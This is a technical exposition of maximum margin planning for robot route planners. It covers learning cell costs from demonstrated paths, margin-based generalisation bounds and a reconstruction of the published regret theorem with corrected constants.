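# Margin-based generalisation bounds for cost functions learned by maximum margin planning

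## Learning a planner's costs from demonstrated paths, and what a generalisation bound claims

Maximum margin planning teaches a route planner which ground to prefer, using routes that a person has chosen. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced it in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006) with outdoor mobile robots in mind. Such a robot's software usually has a perception part, which turns sensor readings into a description of the terrain, and a planning part, which searches a map of costs for the lowest-cost route to the goal. Engineers used to convert terrain descriptions into costs by hand, adjusting the cost of grass against the cost of gravel until the robot behaved as they wanted. People find it easier to draw the desired route than to specify these costs, so the method infers the costs from the drawn routes.

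The costs learned from demonstrated paths are meant to work on new maps. The project page *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, describes a user who traces a road on one satellite image, after which the planner follows roads on new images. If the user 
instead draws a route under the trees, the planner learns to stay under tree cover. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the average loss on new maps. The limit holds with a stated probability and depends on quantities that we can compute from the training maps or assume in advance.

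### The map, the costs and the planner

We can represent the terrain as a grid of cells, where a robot can move from a cell to any of its eight neighbours. Each cell c has a feature vector φ(c) of d numbers. In the first of the 2006 experiments, these features came from a single overhead image. The researchers sorted its colours into five classes and added smoothed copies so that each cell's features also reflected its surroundings. The learner chooses a weight vector w, also of d numbers, and the cost of a cell is the dot product w·φ(c).

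The path features F(p) are the sum of the feature vectors of the cells along a path p, and the path's cost is w·F(p). The norm of F(p) is at most RH, where R is the largest norm of any single cell's feature vector and H is the number of cells on the longest allowed path. A planning problem consists of a map with its features, a start, a goal and the set of allowed paths. The planner, typically Dijkstra's algorithm or A-star, returns the lowest-cost allowed path.

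The 2006 paper describes this set-up using rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed, and Markov decision processes, in which a move may have a random outcome. The grid is the special case without randomness. *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, describes the same set-up using costs. From here on, γ is the margin, although the 2006 paper uses γ for a penalty on violated constraints.

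For the i-th training problem, the demonstrator supplies a path pᵢ. The path loss Lᵢ(p) measures how far another path p departs from pᵢ. The simplest version counts the cells on p that the demonstrator did not visit. In the 2006 experiments, a smoothed count that penalises cells near the demonstrated path less worked somewhat better.

An alternative to learning costs is to train a classifier to copy the demonstrator's next move. Ratliff and colleagues tried this in 2006. Their classifier typically predicted the next cell with 70–85% accuracy, and the resulting paths matched the demonstrations poorly. If errors were independent, a classifier that is right 85% of the time would get 50 moves in a row right about three times in 10,000 (own arithmetic). A planner that uses learned costs at least always returns a connected path to the goal.

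### The objective

The learner looks for weights under which each demonstrated path is cheaper than every alternative on its map, by an amount that grows with the alternative's path loss:

w·F(pᵢ) ≤ w·F(p) − Lᵢ(p)  for every allowed path p.

Under this loss-scaled margin, a path with two cells off the demonstration must cost at least 2 more than the demonstrated path, and a path with forty such cells at least 40 more. There is one inequality per path, far too many to write down, but they all hold if the inequality holds for the path with the smallest cost minus loss. The planner can find that path by subtracting from each cell's cost the loss for entering it, then planning on the altered map.

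Two things are still missing. Doubling w doubles every difference in cost, so weights that put the demonstration even slightly ahead can meet any margin simply by growing, and the requirement means nothing without a charge on the size of w. Demonstrators are also inconsistent, so there may be no weights that satisfy everything. The maximum margin planning objective deals with both. It asks for the w that minimises

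(1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,  where hᵢ(w) = w·F(pᵢ) − minₚ [w·F(p) − Lᵢ(p)].

Here n is the number of demonstrations and hᵢ is the structured hinge loss, the amount by which w violates the strictest inequality for problem i. This hinge loss is never negative, because the minimum includes the demonstrated path, whose path loss is zero. The constant λ sets how much misfit to accept for a smaller weight norm.

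For example, suppose a map has only two paths (own arithmetic). The demonstrator takes the one with eight road cells. The other is a shortcut that shares the first and last of these cells and crosses three grass cells in between, so its path loss is 3. One feature marks road cells, and the other marks grass cells.

| Weights (road, grass) | Cost of road | Cost of shortcut | Planned path | Path loss | Hinge loss |
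|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8 | 5 | shortcut | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 2.5) | 8 | 9.5 | road | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 3) | 8 | 11 | road | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the hinge loss is positive even though the plan is right, because the shortcut's cost exceeds the plan's by only 1.5, less than the required margin of 3. *Learning to Search* points out that with only two allowed paths and a loss that counts disagreements, the problem reduces to an ordinary support vector machine, the standard margin-maximising classifier for two classes.

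The path loss itself makes a bad training target. It jumps from 3 to 0 at the weights where the planned path switches, and is flat everywhere else. The hinge loss is convex, so simple descent methods can minimise it, and it can stand in for the path loss because it is never the smaller of the two. Let p̂ be the path that the planner returns under w. Then

Lᵢ(p̂) ≤ w·F(pᵢ) − w·F(p̂) + Lᵢ(p̂), because p̂ costs no more than pᵢ,

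and the right-hand side is at most w·F(pᵢ) − minₚ [w·F(p) − Lᵢ(p)] = hᵢ(w), because p̂ is one of the paths in the minimum.

The proof assumes that the demonstrated path is among the allowed ones and that the planner finds the lowest-cost path. If the planner's path may exceed the lowest cost by up to ε, the path loss is at most hᵢ(w) + ε (own derivation). The demonstrator need not have been minimising any cost. The inequality can be quite loose. In the first row of the table, the hinge loss is twice the path loss, and with all weights at zero, the hinge loss equals the largest path loss anywhere on the map.

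The regret theorem in the 2006 paper is for the plain, unsquared objective above, but the paper's experiments used a closely related one. The paper also allows a more general objective in which the hinge losses are squared and weighted, and the experiments divided each hinge loss by the length of the demonstrated path before squaring it.

### What is sampled

A theorem about new maps requires some link between them and the training maps. The usual assumption is that the n training problems and all future ones are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, where each problem consists of a map, a start, a goal and a demonstrated path. *Structured Prediction Theory Based on Factor Graph Complexity* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2016) makes this assumption for structured prediction in general, which is the branch of machine learning that predicts composite objects such as sequences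 of word tags or parse trees. In planning, the input is the map with its start and goal, and the output is the demonstrated path.

Each independent example is therefore a whole planning problem. A demonstration 200 cells long counts once, since its cells are neighbours and each move constrains the next. Ten routes on one satellite image are not ten independent draws of a map either, because they share the terrain, season and light. *Fine-grained Generalization Analysis of Structured Output Prediction* (Mustafa, Lei and colleagues, 2021) notes the same difficulty in language data, where sentences from one document depend on each other, and extends its theory to weakly dependent examples. The first 2006 experiment is further from the independence assumption, since it trained on a single demonstration in one region of a map and tested on another region. Its result is good evidence that the method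 can learn a behaviour, but the bounds do not describe that situation. Bounds of this kind also do not cover a robot that learned in the desert and then has to cross a forest.

The *training loss* of w is the average path loss of the paths planned with w on the n training problems. The *expected loss* is the average path loss over all the problems the source might produce. The *gap* is the expected loss minus the training loss. Cortes and colleagues write R for the expected loss, which is different from the feature bound.

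If someone fixed w before seeing any data, the gap would be easy to control. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, puts it below M√(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ, where M is the largest possible loss. For a per-step loss between 0 and 1, a hundred demonstrations and δ = 0.05, that is 0.12 (own arithmetic). But the learner chooses w after seeing the training problems, and chooses it because it does well on them. The training loss of such a w is biased downwards. A bound has to allow for this, and a common way is to make it hold for all candidate weight vectors at once. It then typically has the form

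expected path loss ≤ average training hinge loss + complexity term + confidence term.

The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality or something close to it. The complexity term accounts for using the training data to choose the cost function, and most of the theory is about how large this term has to be. The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the training set, so the inequality may fail if the draw is unlucky. Even when it holds, it limits only the average loss, and the plan on any one new map can still be bad. A bound is called vacuous when its right-hand side exceeds the largest possible path loss, because it is then true but useless.

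### Why counting paths fails

A planner resembles a classifier whose input is a map and whose classes are the allowed paths. Bounds already exist for classifiers with many classes, but they grow with the number of classes, which is a problem when there are so many paths. According to Mustafa and colleagues, the early bounds grew at least linearly with that number, later ones with its square root, and some recent ones with its logarithm.

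Exact path counts are available for small grids. According to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *A007764 Number of nonintersecting (or self-avoiding) rook paths joining opposite corners*, a 4 × 4 grid has 184 corner-to-corner paths that never visit a point twice, and a 10 × 10 grid has 41,044,208,702,632,496,804. These counts exclude diagonal moves, which could only add more paths. An 11 × 11 grid has about 1.6 × 10²⁴ paths, which agrees with Donald Knuth's estimate from random sampling, reported in *Self-avoiding walks crossing a square*.

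For a bound proportional to √(K/n), with K classes and n demonstrations, reducing √(K/n) to 0.1 on the 10 × 10 grid would take around 4 × 10²¹ demonstrations (own arithmetic). Real maps are much larger.

Taking the logarithm of the number of paths helps only to a limited extent, because the logarithm still grows with the number of cells. Guttmann and Jensen (2022), in *Self-avoiding walks and polygons crossing a domain*, report that the number of self-avoiding walks across an L × L square grows as a constant raised to the power L². Halving the width of the cells therefore roughly quadruples the logarithm, although the ground and the sensible routes across it have not changed.

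Most of those paths wind over the whole map, and no planner would return them under reasonable costs. *Self-Avoiding Walks of a Rook on a Chessboard* gives the number of shortest corner-to-corner paths as a binomial coefficient, which is 48,620 for the 10 × 10 grid (own arithmetic). A robot with eight possible moves has at most 8ᴴ paths of up to H cells from a given start, and the logarithm of that bound is H ln 8. Limiting path length therefore has much the same effect as limiting the number of paths.

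A deeper objection to counting the 10¹⁹ paths is that the learner sets only d weights, which together determine the cost of every path, so it cannot score each path separately. Swapping one cell in a path changes its cost by at most 2R‖w‖, whatever else is on the map. Bounds for structured prediction try to exploit this shared structure. They also depend on the loss. Ratliff and colleagues remarked in 2006 that their bound would be much weaker, and would scale with the size of the domain, if the loss counted every departure from the demonstration equally. *Learning to Search* later claimed that, on their theory, generalisation does not depend on the size of the discretised problem. However, a finer grid also makes paths longer, so the claim must account for H too.

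### Three routes to a proof

The first route starts from online learning, where the planning problems arrive one at a time. The learner plans on problem t with its current weights wₜ, then sees the demonstrated path, incurs the hinge loss hₜ(wₜ) and adjusts the weights. Unlike a training loss, hₜ(wₜ) tests wₜ on a problem that was not used to choose it. Over n rounds, the average of these losses lies close to the average expected loss of the weight vectors w₁ to wₙ. Because the hinge loss is convex, the mean of those vectors has an expected loss no larger than that average. A regret bound then shows that the observed losses were low by comparing them with those of the best fixed weights in hindsight. The argument does not involve counting paths. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007) took this route in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, and they stress that the guarantee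 applies to the averaged weights, not the last ones. (Their T, the number of examples, is n here.)

A different approach uses covering numbers, which exploit the fact that many of the infinitely many weight vectors give almost the same costs. A cover is a finite set of weight vectors such that every weight vector is close to one in the set, and the covering number is the size of the smallest cover. One applies Hoeffding's inequality to each member of the cover, adds up the probabilities of failure, and adds a small term to the bound for the difference between a member and its neighbours. In 2003, Taskar, Guestrin and Koller used covering numbers in *Max-Margin Markov Networks* to prove one of the first margin bounds in structured prediction.

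A crude version for planning fits in a paragraph (own derivation). Let the candidates be all w with norm at most B. The features of any path have norm at most HR, so two weight vectors within ε/(HR) of each other assign every path, on every map, costs that differ by at most ε. Their hinge losses then differ by at most 2ε; Mustafa and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for their margin loss and emphasise that the number of outputs does not enter. A standard volume argument covers the candidates with at most (1 + 2BHR/ε)ᵈ members. If the path loss is at most 1 per cell, it never exceeds H, and one can cap the hinge loss at H for the purposes of Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all candidates together,

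expected path loss ≤ average training hinge loss + 4ε + H√[(d ln(1 + 2BHR/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With 10 features, paths of up to 100 cells, B = R = 1, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, the terms after the training loss come to about 21 cells. This guarantee is weak but not vacuous, and it now depends on the number of features, d, rather than the number of paths, 10¹⁹. Sharper arguments can replace the dependence on d with one on the weight norm.

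The third route uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the candidates can fit pure noise. Each training problem gets a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and we look for the candidate whose losses line up best with the signs, meaning the one that maximises (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ hᵢ(w). The Rademacher complexity is the average of this maximum over all assignments of signs. A low training loss is weak evidence of low loss on new problems if the class is rich enough to match almost any pattern of signs, and good evidence if the class is too limited to do so.

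The calculation is short for costs alone, without the minimum over paths. Among weight vectors of norm at most B, the best fit to the random signs is (B/n)‖Σᵢ σᵢ F(pᵢ)‖. Its average is at most BHR/√n because the signs largely cancel. This bound depends on the weight norm, the path length and the feature bound, but not on the number of features. The hinge loss also contains the lowest loss-adjusted cost among all allowed paths, and extending the estimate to include that minimum is the hard part. For weights with bounded Euclidean norm, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that grows with the square root of the number of values that a local piece of the output can take. Mustafa and colleagues reduce this dependence to a logarithm.

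## The margin and its relation to the weight norm

The Rademacher estimate BHR/√n is small when B, the largest weight norm among the candidates, is small. But very small weights cannot give each demonstrated path a lower cost than the alternative paths by the required margin. The necessary weight norm depends on how we define the margin and how much the features of the alternative paths differ from those of the demonstration.

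For an alternative path p on the same map as the demonstrated path pᵢ, let ΔF(p) = F(p) − F(pᵢ) be the difference in their path features. Then w·ΔF(p) is the cost of p minus the cost of the demonstrated path.

### Fixed margin, loss-scaled margin and slack rescaling

A fixed margin treats all wrong paths alike:

w·ΔF(p) ≥ 1  for every allowed path p other than pᵢ.

*Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables* (Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues, 2005) starts by extending the fixed margin of 1 in the ordinary support vector machine to outputs such as parse trees. In planning, this means that a path with one cell out of place and a path that crosses the whole map the wrong way must each cost at least 1 more than the demonstration.

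The loss-scaled margin of maximum margin planning replaces the 1 with the path loss:

w·ΔF(p) ≥ Lᵢ(p)  for every allowed path p.

The fixed margin is the special case in which every path other than the demonstration has a loss of 1. According to the 2006 paper, this kind of loss would weaken its bound.

Slack rescaling, which Tsochantaridis and colleagues proposed, keeps the fixed requirement but multiplies any violation by the path loss. The two penalties for demonstration i are

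loss-scaled margin: maxₚ [Lᵢ(p) − w·ΔF(p)]

slack rescaling: maxₚ Lᵢ(p)·[1 − w·ΔF(p)], or zero if this is negative.

The loss-scaled penalty is the structured hinge loss. Like it, the slack-rescaling penalty is never below the path loss of the planned path. The two differ most for paths that have a high loss but already cost more than the demonstration. Suppose a path has a loss of 10 and costs 4 more than the demonstration. Slack rescaling gives no penalty, because it only requires the path to cost 1 more. The loss-scaled penalty requires it to cost 10 more, so the penalty is 6 (own arithmetic). If we allow no violations, there is no slack to rescale, and slack rescaling gives the same weights as the fixed margin.

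Maximum margin planning uses the loss-scaled version, which is much easier to compute than slack rescaling. The loss-scaled penalty is a sum over cells, so the planner can find the worst path on the loss-adjusted map. Slack rescaling multiplies two such sums, and no adjustment of individual cell costs reproduces the product. *Learning latent variable structured prediction models with Gaussian perturbations* (2018) gives this difficulty as the reason slack rescaling has been less popular. *Fast and Scalable Structural SVM with Slack Rescaling* (2015) reports that slack rescaling often predicts better, and shows how to solve its search problem exactly using a solver for the additive problem, sometimes slightly modified.

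In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues compared a loss-scaled margin with a fixed one on reading handwritten words. They trained on 600 examples and tested on 5,500, using ten splits of the data. The loss-scaled margin gave noticeably lower test error than the fixed margin, both per letter and per word. The perceptron, an older algorithm that requires no margin, had the highest error. All three used the same regularisation constant, but a margin that grows with the number of wrong letters needs larger weights than a margin of 1, so some of the difference may come from the strength of the regularisation.

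### Why the smallest weights have the largest margin

We can state the loss-scaled problem in two ways when the demonstrations are separable. We can fix the weight norm at 1 and find the largest γ such that w·ΔF(p) ≥ γLᵢ(p) for every demonstration i and every path p. Or we can require w·ΔF(p) ≥ Lᵢ(p) and find the weights with the smallest norm.

To get from the first problem to the second, take weights of norm 1 with margin γ > 0 and divide them by γ. Every cost advantage grows by the factor 1/γ, so each is now at least the path loss, and the norm of the weights is 1/γ. To go back, take any weights v that satisfy the second requirement and divide them by ‖v‖. The result has norm 1, and its advantage per unit of path loss is at least 1/‖v‖. The largest margin therefore belongs to the smallest weights, and for those weights

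γ = 1/‖w‖.

Taskar and colleagues call this step a standard transformation, and Tsochantaridis and colleagues use it for the fixed margin. In *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) prove the corresponding result when the required advantage is proportional to the length of ΔF(p). They study how to infer a cost function from someone's decisions, and they note that maximum margin planning is a special case of their general formulation.

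The argument relies on being free to rescale the weights: if w is allowed, then so is any positive multiple of it.

Learned weights need not satisfy the requirement exactly. Let m be the smallest ratio of cost advantage to path loss under w, over all demonstrations and all paths with positive loss. The margin is then γ = m/‖w‖, which reduces to 1/‖w‖ when m is 1. Multiplying the weights by ten multiplies m and ‖w‖ by ten, so γ does not change.

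The units of the features matter too. If we multiply every feature by ten, the weights can shrink by a factor of ten without changing any cost. The norm falls and γ rises tenfold, although nothing about the planner has changed. The feature bound R also rises tenfold, so the combination

R/γ = R‖w‖/m

stays the same. Generalisation bounds for these methods contain this combination or something close to it. The theorem of Taskar and colleagues contains the product of a feature bound and the weight norm, divided by a margin, and so does the bound of Cortes and colleagues for weights of limited Euclidean norm. In both cases the symbol for the margin (γ in one paper, ρ in the other) corresponds to m here. A small weight norm on its own therefore says little about a bound.

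Rescaling a single feature, for example by changing its units, can change both R/γ and the learned plans. Ratliff and colleagues note in *Learning to Search* that a feature with ten times the range of another will probably dominate the learned cost, because a tiny weight on it has as much effect as a large weight on the other.

### A map with road and grass

In an example map, three routes lead from start to goal. The cell counts here exclude the start and goal cells, which all routes share. The demonstration crosses eight road cells. A mixed route has two road cells, both on the demonstrated path, and four grass cells, so its path loss is 4. A grass route has five grass cells and a path loss of 5. One feature marks road and the other marks grass, so R is 1 and the two weights are the costs r and g of a road cell and a grass cell. Every cell must cost at least 0.1.

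The mixed route requires 2r + 4g − 8r ≥ 4, or g ≥ 1 + 1.5r. The grass route requires 5g − 8r ≥ 5, or g ≥ 1 + 1.6r, which is the stricter limit because r is positive. Raising the cost of road also raises the minimum cost of grass, so the smallest weights are r = 0.1, its minimum, and g = 1.16 (own arithmetic, as are the later figures for this map).

| Route | Road cells | Grass cells | Path loss | Cost | Demonstration's advantage |
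|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | – |
| Mixed | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.84 | 4.04 |
| Grass | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5.80 | 5.00 |

Both requirements hold, the second with equality. The weight norm is √(0.1² + 1.16²), or about 1.16, and the margin γ is about 0.86. When we scale the weights to norm 1, the advantage over the grass route becomes 4.29, or 0.86 per unit of that route's path loss.

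The margin also measures how much feature error the result can tolerate. With weights of norm 1, an error of length e in ΔF(p) changes the cost advantage by at most e. The demonstration therefore has a lower cost than the grass route as long as the error in their feature difference is less than 4.29. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues similarly interpret their own margin as resistance to disturbances in the training data.

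### How positive costs raise the norm

If costs could be negative, the smallest weights that satisfy both requirements would be about −0.46 for road and 0.31 for grass. This weight vector is less than half the length of (0.1, 1.16). Rewarding the robot for using the road separates the routes with smaller weights because the demonstration has so many road cells.

| Lowest allowed cell cost | Road cost | Grass cost | Weight norm | Margin γ |
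|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.46 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.79 | 0.36 |

An ordinary route planner cannot use negative costs. If road cells cost −0.46, a robot can lower the cost of its route indefinitely by driving back and forth along the road. Zero costs are also a problem, because a long wander along the road then costs no more than a direct drive. A-star speeds up its search with an estimate of the remaining cost, which must never exceed the true value. If every cell costs at least 0.1, a goal 50 moves away costs at least 5 to reach, so the search can use 5 as its estimate. Ratliff and colleagues explained in 2006 that costs must be strictly positive to ensure that a usable estimate exists.

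Requiring positive costs rules out some candidate weights, so it can raise the smallest norm but not lower it. The norm stays the same if the smallest-norm weights already give positive costs. The 2006 paper describes two ways to enforce the requirement. If all features are non-negative, the learner can set any weight of the wrong sign to zero after each step. Alternatively, it can repeatedly correct the weights for whichever cell violates its limit most. *Learning to Search* describes the limit as a positive constant that the cost of every cell in the training examples must exceed. A cell on a new map could still have a cost below this constant if its combination of features did not occur in training.

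A lower limit on costs, such as 0.1, also breaks the identity between norm and margin, because it stops us from shrinking the weights freely. With a road cost of 0.1 and a grass cost of 10, the norm is about 10 and the demonstration's advantage is at least 9.84 per unit of path loss, so γ is 0.98. The smallest allowed weights give only 0.86, so the smallest norm no longer guarantees the largest margin. If costs only have to be non-negative, the identity still holds, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a cost's sign.

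*Learning to Search* also develops a method that learns the logarithm of the cost, which guarantees positive costs everywhere. Those costs are no longer a weighted sum of the features, so the relation between weight norm and margin does not carry over to them directly.

### Cases that test the definition

If all costs are zero, every path is a minimum-cost path, including the demonstrated one. Ratliff and colleagues noted in 2006 that this makes the usual form of inverse reinforcement learning (inferring someone's rewards from their behaviour) ill-posed, and Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues exclude the zero vector for the same reason. The loss-scaled margin already excludes it, since a cost advantage of zero is less than any positive path loss. If the learner may violate the margin requirements for a penalty, zero weights are allowed again but heavily penalised. On the road and grass map,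 without the lower limit on costs, their hinge loss would be 5.

Multiplying all costs by ten gives 1 for road and 11.6 for grass. The cost advantages rise to 40.4 and 50, but the planner chooses the same paths and γ is still 0.86. The reciprocal of the new norm is 0.086, which is not the margin because the smallest advantage per unit of loss is now 10 rather than 1. The training objective is lower for the smaller weights, since the hinge loss is zero in both cases and the squared-norm penalty is a hundred times higher for the larger weights.

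Changing the units of the path loss can change the plans. Tsochantaridis and colleagues count it as an advantage of slack rescaling that the weights stay exactly the same if we multiply all losses by a constant and adjust the penalty constant to match. With the loss-scaled margin, multiplying all losses by η and dividing λ by η makes the best weights η times as large, but the plans stay the same (own derivation). A lower limit on cell costs can break this equivalence. If we count the path loss in tens of cells and keep the limit at 0.1, the smallest weights become 0.1 for road and 0.26 for grass. One grass cell is then worth 2.6 road cells instead of 11.6, so the planner would now cross a grass cell to save three road cells.

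Two routes with identical features are a harder problem. Suppose a second road, also eight cells long, runs parallel to the first and shares no cells with it. Its path loss is 8, but ΔF is zero, so both roads have the same cost under any weights. No positive margin exists, and the hinge loss is at least 8 for any weights. The fixed margin can't be satisfied either. The margin of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues can, because it requires no advantage when the features are the same, but the planner still can't favour the demonstrated road without a feature that distinguishes the two.

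Routes whose features are only similar to the demonstration's can also reduce γ. For any weights, the cost advantage is at most ‖w‖ times the length of ΔF(p), so γ cannot exceed ‖ΔF(p)‖/Lᵢ(p) for any alternative (own derivation). Suppose the second road is twelve cells long and shares two cells with the first, so its path loss is 10. A planner with positive costs would never choose it over the demonstration, because it is four road cells longer. The loss-scaled margin nevertheless requires those four cells to cost at least 10 in total. The smallest weights rise to 2.5 for road and 5 for grass, and γ falls from 0.86 to 0.18.

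Tsochantaridis and colleagues raise this objection to loss-scaled margins in general: an output with a large loss can determine the weights even when the predictor is not close to choosing it. On a map, the problem is less severe for routes over bad ground, since each extra grass cell adds to the cost as well as to the loss, and worse for long detours over good ground. Under a fixed margin, the second road would need only 0.25 per road cell.

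The comparison reverses for a near-copy of the demonstration. Suppose a fourth route is added to the original three. It matches the demonstration except that one road cell is replaced by a cell at the road's edge, whose features are 0.9 for road and 0.1 for grass. If the loss is smoothed so that this cell counts as only 0.1, the loss-scaled margin requires the new route to cost at least 0.1 more than the demonstration. It costs 0.1(g − r) more, which is already 0.106 with the weights (0.1, 1.16), so the margin does not change.

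Under a fixed margin, the near-copy must cost at least 1 more than the demonstration. Without the near-copy, the smallest weights that satisfy a fixed margin are 0.1 and 0.4, with a norm of 0.41. Adding this one harmless variation forces the grass cost up to 10.1, which makes the weight vector about 25 times as long. Slack rescaling reduces this effect when it allows violations. At the weights (0.1, 0.4), the near-copy falls short of the required margin by 0.97, but the penalty is only a tenth of that.

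The loss-scaled margin is smaller for near-copies of the demonstration only if the loss function gives them a low loss. If the edge cell counted as a full error, the grass cost would have to rise to 10.1 here too. The smoothed loss used in the 2006 experiments gives near-copies a low loss, and Ratliff and colleagues recommend it in *Learning to Search* when the demonstrations are noisy. A person tracing a road by hand will often be a cell to one side of the best line, and a smoothed loss keeps such small differences from determining the weights.

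## The bound proved for maximum margin planning itself

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich stated two regret theorems for maximum margin planning, one in 2006 and one in 2007. Both concern the online learner described earlier, which plans a path p̂ₜ on problem t with weights wₜ, then corrects the weights with step size 1/(λt) after seeing the demonstrated path pₜ. The theorems bound the total path loss of the planned paths. A separate argument converts this into a bound on the expected loss on new maps.

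### The two theorems

The 2006 theorem of Ratliff and colleagues is for separable demonstrations. It assumes that every cell's feature vector has norm at most 1, and that some fixed weight vector w* has zero hinge loss on all n problems. Then

Σₜ Lₜ(p̂ₜ) ≤ (1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖w*‖²,

and setting λ = √(1 + ln n)/(‖w*‖√n) is said to give

Σₜ Lₜ(p̂ₜ) ≤ ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)).

The smallest separating weights have norm 1/γ, so the total loss is at most √(n(1 + ln n))/γ. The bound on the average loss per problem therefore shrinks a little more slowly than 1/√n. Choosing λ requires knowing n and the achievable margin before the first problem arrives.

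The 2007 theorem drops the assumption that the demonstrations are separable. Ratliff and colleagues simply add the total hinge loss of w* to the right-hand side:

Σₜ Lₜ(p̂ₜ) ≤ Σₜ hₜ(w*) + ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)).

Here w* can be any fixed weight vector.

Neither paper includes a proof. The 2006 paper refers to the appendix of an extended version, but its footnote has "(removed for review)" where the web address should be. The 2007 paper also refers to an extended version. The abstract of a workshop paper by the same three people, *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning* (2006), reports the regret result, and the abstract of Ratliff's 2009 thesis mentions "strong generalization and regret bounds". A search found no public copy of the missing proofs. However, the result can be reconstructed from the main tool named in the papers, a theorem on online learning by Hazan, Kalai and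 colleagues in *Logarithmic Regret Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization* (2006).

### Deriving the regret bound

The derivation in this part follows the proof of Hazan and colleagues, except for the treatment of the gradient at the end, which is our own. (Their H is a curvature constant, which is λ here, and their T is n.)

The objective for a single problem is cₜ(w) = hₜ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². The hinge loss has kinks, so it does not have a gradient everywhere, but it always has a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the function at one point and lies nowhere above it. To compute one, let qₜ be the path with the lowest cost minus loss under wₜ. Then aₜ = F(pₜ) − F(qₜ) is a subgradient of the hinge loss, gₜ = aₜ + λwₜ is a subgradient of cₜ, and the update is

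wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − gₜ/(λt).

The update raises the cost of features that qₜ has more of than the demonstration, lowers the cost of those it has less of, and shrinks all the weights slightly.

The squared-norm penalty makes cₜ curve upwards, so cₜ exceeds the touching plane by at least λ/2 times the squared distance from wₜ. At w*, this gives

cₜ(wₜ) − cₜ(w*) ≤ gₜ·(wₜ − w*) − (λ/2)‖wₜ − w*‖².

Expanding ‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² with the update rule gives

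gₜ·(wₜ − w*) = (λt/2)(‖wₜ − w*‖² − ‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖²) + ‖gₜ‖²/(2λt).

Putting the second line into the first,

cₜ(wₜ) − cₜ(w*) ≤ (λ/2)[(t − 1)‖wₜ − w*‖² − t‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖²] + ‖gₜ‖²/(2λt).

When we add this up over all n problems, the terms in square brackets cancel, apart from a last one that is negative and can be dropped. This is the reason for the step size 1/(λt). The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is at most 1 + ln n, so if no gₜ is longer than G,

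Σₜ cₜ(wₜ) ≤ Σₜ cₜ(w*) + G²(1 + ln n)/(2λ).

Ratliff and colleagues have the factor 1 + ln n, which is correct, where Hazan and colleagues print ln(n + 1). The proof by Hazan and colleagues drops a term that depends on the distance from the starting point to w*, and their bound fails in a simple case (own check). With one round, the function (λ/2)w² on an interval around zero, and a start at the edge of the interval, the regret is G²/(2λ), but their bound is only 0.69 times that.

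It remains to bound gₜ, which has a part from the hinge loss and a part from the penalty. Let A be the greatest length of ΔF(p) over all problems and allowed paths, so that ‖aₜ‖ ≤ A. Since ‖gₜ‖² ≤ 2A² + 2λ²‖wₜ‖², the last term of the inequality for problem t is at most A²/(λt) + λ‖wₜ‖²/t. The left-hand side contains (λ/2)‖wₜ‖², which is enough to absorb the second piece from t = 2 onwards, and at t = 1 the piece is zero if the weights start at zero. What is left is

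Σₜ hₜ(wₜ) ≤ Σₜ hₜ(w*) + (nλ/2)‖w*‖² + A²(1 + ln n)/λ.

The path loss never exceeds the hinge loss, so the same limit applies to the total path loss. If the learner moves the weights to the nearest permitted ones after each step, for example to keep costs non-negative, the expansion becomes an inequality in the direction the proof needs, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. If zero weights are not permitted, starting from non-zero weights w₁ adds λ‖w₁‖²/2 to the limit.

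### Checking the constants

For A = 1, the derived inequality matches the printed one, except that the term with ‖w*‖² is half as large. The printed choice of λ is where the papers go wrong. Substituting it into the printed inequality makes both terms equal to ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)), so the sum is

2‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)),

twice the printed result. The same slip is in both papers. With the derived inequality, the best choice is λ = A√(2(1 + ln n))/(‖w*‖√n), which gives √2·A‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)) (own derivation).

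The printed result would be right if both terms of the inequality were halved, and a small change to the algorithm achieves this (own derivation). Without projection, the subgradient method's weights on problem t are minus the sum of all earlier aₛ, divided by λ(t − 1). Suppose we divide by λt instead. Writing Sₜ for the sum a₁ + … + aₜ, we have

aₜ·wₜ = (‖Sₜ₋₁‖² − ‖Sₜ‖² + ‖aₜ‖²)/(2λt),

and adding these up gives a regret of at most A²(1 + ln n)/(2λ) + (nλ/2)‖w*‖². For A = 1, the printed λ then gives exactly the printed bound. The missing factor of 2 is therefore of little consequence.

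The assumption A = 1 matters more. The theorems assume that each cell's feature norm is at most 1, but A is a length for whole paths and can be as large as 2HR. On the road and grass map of the previous section, R is 1, but the grass route differs from the demonstration by five grass cells and eight road cells, so A is √89, or about 9.4.

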